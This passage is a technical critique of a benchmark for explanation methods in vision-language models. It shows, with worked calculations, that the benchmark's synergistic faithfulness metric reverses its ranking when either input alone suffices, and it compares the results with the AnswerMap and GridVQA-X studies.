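The standard deviations of the overall scores range from 0.10 to 0.14, several times the gap between the best method and the random control. But this spread mostly reflects differences between questions, and every method explained the same questions. In a statistical model that accounts for this, AttnLRP scores 0.029 above random (p < 0.001) and Token Activation Map 0.008 above. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences are small. About two thirds of AttnLRP's average lead over random comes from InternVL.

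AttnLRP and rollout also get nearly the same combined score, but for different reasons. On MMStar, AttnLRP ranks words very well, but its image maps are only slightly better than random. Rollout has the best image maps but is much weaker on words. The combined score is therefore little help in choosing between them for a heat map.

The study concludes that methods designed for vision-language models, such as Token Activation Map and LLaVA-CAM, mark whatever stands out in the picture. In one example, both highlight a bright red mat when the question is about scarves. Rollout also marks the wrong region in an example where the question is whether there is a person in the picture. It highlights machinery in the foreground instead of the person at the far right of a boat.

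Some methods may have ranked low because of how the researchers had to run them. Integrated gradients used only five steps between the baseline input and the real one. AttnLRP ran without a rule that its developers recommend for image encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors. Omitting the rule may have made AttnLRP's image maps worse.

Ky and colleagues also excluded methods such as EAGLE from the benchmark because they score only the image. They left out the methods that pair words with regions, MultiSHAP and FIxLIP, because these need too many model runs, so the results don't show whether pairwise explanations find interactions better than heat maps do.

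### Different rankings for regions and words

Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods separately by image-only and text-only scores. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of −0.06 (p = 0.92), where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. On MMStar, where questions are supposed to need both inputs, the correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.08). They call this an evaluation collapse.

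Low agreement doesn't prove that either test is wrong. Ranking regions and ranking words are different tasks, and a method can be good at one but not the other, as rollout seems to be. The estimate of agreement is also very imprecise because it is based on nine rankings. The flat curves are a better argument against image-only tests because they follow from the formulas.

On all three datasets, every method's image-only score for Qwen2.5-VL-3B was between −0.005 and 0.008, no better than random. Either the answers hardly depended on the regions removed, or the masks did not cover the patches that the maps ranked highest. Measuring the probability of the answer with the whole image blurred would help distinguish these explanations. Gong and colleagues found large differences between methods on the same model, but they used captions, where the prompt reveals much less of the answer.

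### The end points and the Shapley check

At k = 0, both parts of the metric are zero for every method. At k = 1, the program has removed or restored everything, so both parts equal the four-term difference for the whole image and the whole text, regardless of the ranking. Methods can differ only between these two points, by how early the interaction appears. This helps explain why the random control scores 0.073 rather than zero.

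In the simplified example, a correct explanation scores three times as much as a random one, while AttnLRP scores 1.4 times as much. Real answers depend on many words and patches, so a ratio of three isn't a realistic target. But the benchmark doesn't estimate what a perfect explanation would score, so it's hard to judge how good 0.102 is.

To validate the metric, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 image-question pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.92. Computing the index for individual words and patches was impossible, so they grouped them into eight players. For each k, the top-ranked regions formed one player and the top-ranked words another. They divided everything else at random into six groups, each containing both regions and words. Eight players have only 256 combinations, so they could compute the index exactly, though this took 281 seconds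 per pair.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. Both compute the interaction between the same two groups, the top-ranked regions and the top-ranked words. The Shapley index takes a weighted average of the four-term difference over every combination of the six background groups. The metric uses only two of these combinations, all six groups visible and none visible, which together carry 2/7 of the total weight in the index.

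The correlation shows that the two extreme contexts are a good substitute for the ones in between, so using only those two to save time is justified. But it doesn't show that the metric identifies the better explanation, because random explanations alone had a correlation of 0.90. This is probably because some questions involve more interaction than others, which affects both measures.

### When a correct explanation scores lowest

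The metric fails in the situation that motivated it. Return to the prompt that contains the sentence about the red mug, and suppose that the mug patch or the word "red" is enough for the answer. A correct explanation ranks both first. After the first deletion step, removing both gives 0, removing either alone gives 1, and the complete input gives 1:

syn_del = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

After the first insertion step, both together give 1, either alone gives 1, and the empty input gives 0:

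syn_ins = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The correct explanation therefore scores −1. For a random explanation, the difference stays at 0 until the program has removed or restored both inputs, so it averages about −1/3. An explanation that ranks the patch and the word last scores about 0, the best of the three.

Let p be 1 if the patch is visible and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the word is visible and 0 otherwise. When the model needs both, f = p·t. When either is enough, f = p + t − p·t. The four-term difference cancels the single terms and keeps only the product, which has the opposite sign in the two cases, so every explanation gets the opposite score and the ranking reverses.

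The next table compares three tests in both cases. The scores for the image-only and joint tests are insertion minus deletion. The joint test removes or restores regions and words together, without subtracting their separate effects. These figures, like the example above, are calculations from the published formulas and don't appear in the paper by Ky and colleagues.

| Position in the ranking | Both needed: image-only | Both needed: joint | Both needed: synergistic | Either enough: image-only | Either enough: joint | Either enough: synergistic |
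|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and word first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Word first, patch random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both random | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Patch and word last | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ky and colleagues say that an explanation scores high if and only if it finds synergistic features, which is consistent with a negative score for redundant features. But they present the metric as a way to evaluate explanations despite redundancy, and they don't correct for the change of sign anywhere in the paper or its appendices. The Shapley check can't detect the problem because the Shapley index is also negative when either input alone is enough.

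On a mixed dataset, the scores from the two kinds of question partly cancel out. If 60% of questions need both inputs and either is enough for the other 40%, correct explanations average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and random ones about 0.07. Correct explanations still score higher, but the gap is only about 0.13, compared with 0.67 if every question needed both inputs. If either input is enough for most questions, random explanations score higher than correct ones.

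The random control has a positive average on all three datasets, which suggests that synergy outweighs redundancy in the benchmark. However, the researchers chose the datasets to limit language priors, so they tested the metric where redundancy should be less of a problem. If a model ignores the image completely, every explanation scores zero, so the metric is uninformative but doesn't reverse the ranking.

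Measured interaction can also be negative in trained networks. Wenderoth and colleagues tested SHAPE, an older signed measure of interaction, on small networks and artificial data. Its score was 27.6% when the task required both inputs and −47.1% when both inputs carried the same information.

One possible correction is to divide each explanation's score by the value at k = 1, which is the same for every method. In both simplified cases, a correct explanation would then score 1 and a random one 1/3. The correction fails when this value is close to zero, which can happen when synergy and redundancy cancel. A negative value can also mean conflict, as *MultiSHAP* notes, and dividing by it would hide the difference.

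The joint test needs no correction in these examples. *Tracing the Evidence* uses this kind of test on decoder models and reports that its method, VTRACE, improves joint insertion by 7.1% and lowers joint deletion by 18.0%. VTRACE also outperforms the other methods when only image tokens are removed. However, the joint test can't separate an interaction from two independent effects. An explanation can also get half the available score by ranking the words correctly and the regions at random, as the table shows.

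### Attention rollout in two studies

Attention rollout came second in the benchmark by Ky and colleagues but performed close to chance in *AnswerMap*. Deleting the region it ranked highest changed 9.5% of correct answers on TextVQA, barely more than deleting a random region. Its agreement with the model's own pointing was 0.457, slightly below chance. Token Activation Map did much better in both *AnswerMap* tests but was barely above random in the benchmark by Ky and colleagues. Relevance propagation scored well above random in both studies.

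The deletion test in *AnswerMap* covers a fixed eighth of the image and counts changed answers, while synergistic faithfulness also removes words and averages over every amount of removal. Because the studies measure different things, their results are not enough to conclude that rollout is bad at finding necessary regions and good at finding interactions.

The image-only scores rule out that explanation, because they keep the text complete, as *AnswerMap* does, and rollout is still at or near the top on both LLaVA and InternVL. The disagreement must come at least partly from something else, such as the models, the questions, the amount removed or the code. The choice between grey and blur matters little, since rollout changed 9.5% of answers with either filler in *AnswerMap*.

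Papers probably disagree about Token Activation Map partly because they tested it on different models. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), which introduced EAGLE, found that Token Activation Map works well on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 but poorly on LLaVA-1.5. *AnswerMap* tested it on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, while LLaVA-1.5 is one of the three models in the benchmark. If the benchmark used the older InternVL2 listed in its appendix, that could also have lowered the method's score.

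The amount of the image removed may also affect the result. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) argues for removing only a small part, because with large masks the result may depend more on how unnatural the picture has become than on how the map ranks the patches. A map that puts the wrong patches first could still do well when the test averages over the whole range of amounts removed, because it ranks the large, empty background last. The same map would fail a test that removes only an eighth of the picture.

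One experiment could decide between these explanations. It would run the same code for rollout, Token Activation Map and relevance propagation on Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same questions and target answers. It would use only questions whose answer changes without the image, so that redundancy can't flatten the curves. It would test each map with image-only deletion twice, once removing an eighth of the image and once over the whole range. For synergistic faithfulness, all methods would share one ranking of the words, so that any difference in their scores would come from their image maps.

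If rollout did well on LLaVA and badly on Qwen3-VL no matter how much of the image was removed, the model would be the cause. If it did well only when scored over the whole range of amounts removed, the amount would be the cause. The experiment should also include a fixed map, made by averaging rollout's maps for other pictures and questions. If the fixed map scored as well as rollout, rollout's success would reflect where important things usually are in a picture and would not be evidence about the effect of the prompt.

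### Grids with known answers

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which regions and words a model uses. The test with four photographs in one picture fixes where each object is, but not how the model reaches its score. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tried to control both in *GridVQA-X*. Their co-author Agarwal had called for explanations of interactions in 2025.

Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes with a question such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" The researchers trained two models with the same architecture. One learned from pictures where some blue pentagons were not left of the circle, so it had to use the circle's position. The other learned from pictures where every blue pentagon was left of the circle, so it could count them all. This shortcut model was 100% accurate on the kind of picture it was trained on and 49% accurate on the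 other kind. On questions that only asked about colour and shape, it remained 100% accurate.

A good explanation should differ between the two models. MultiViz put about 44% of its weight on the relevant objects in both. MultiSHAP located objects much better, but it also highlighted pentagons on the wrong side of the circle. The relation involves a pentagon, the circle and the words "left of", so scores for single word-region pairs may not capture it.

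Belsare and colleagues treat any weight on the misplaced pentagons as an error, because changing them doesn't change the correct answer. But these pentagons may still affect the model's output, since a model can answer correctly and be less confident when there are pentagons on the wrong side. Removing one of them and measuring the output would show whether the weight is an error.

Their criticism of measures for whole datasets is less convincing. They report that EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, and call this a hallucination. But the model needs the words "blue pentagons" to determine which shapes to count, so its answer depends on combining text and image. They also describe EMAP as a search for the smallest change that flips an answer, which is not the method Hessel and Lee proposed, so it is unclear what the 60% figure measures.

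InterSHAP fell from 0.921 for questions with one reference object to 0.629 for questions with three. Belsare and colleagues expected it to rise because questions with more reference objects require more reasoning. But InterSHAP measures the interaction's share of the output, which doesn't have to increase with more reasoning.

*GridVQA-X* doesn't include rollout, AttnLRP or Token Activation Map, and its pictures never repeat information from the text. To fill both gaps, researchers could train a decoder model on grids where a sentence sometimes states the answer. They could then remove the sentence and the relevant shapes separately to confirm that either is enough to answer the question. The correct explanation would be known, and synergistic faithfulness should rank it below a random one if the calculation above carries over to trained models.
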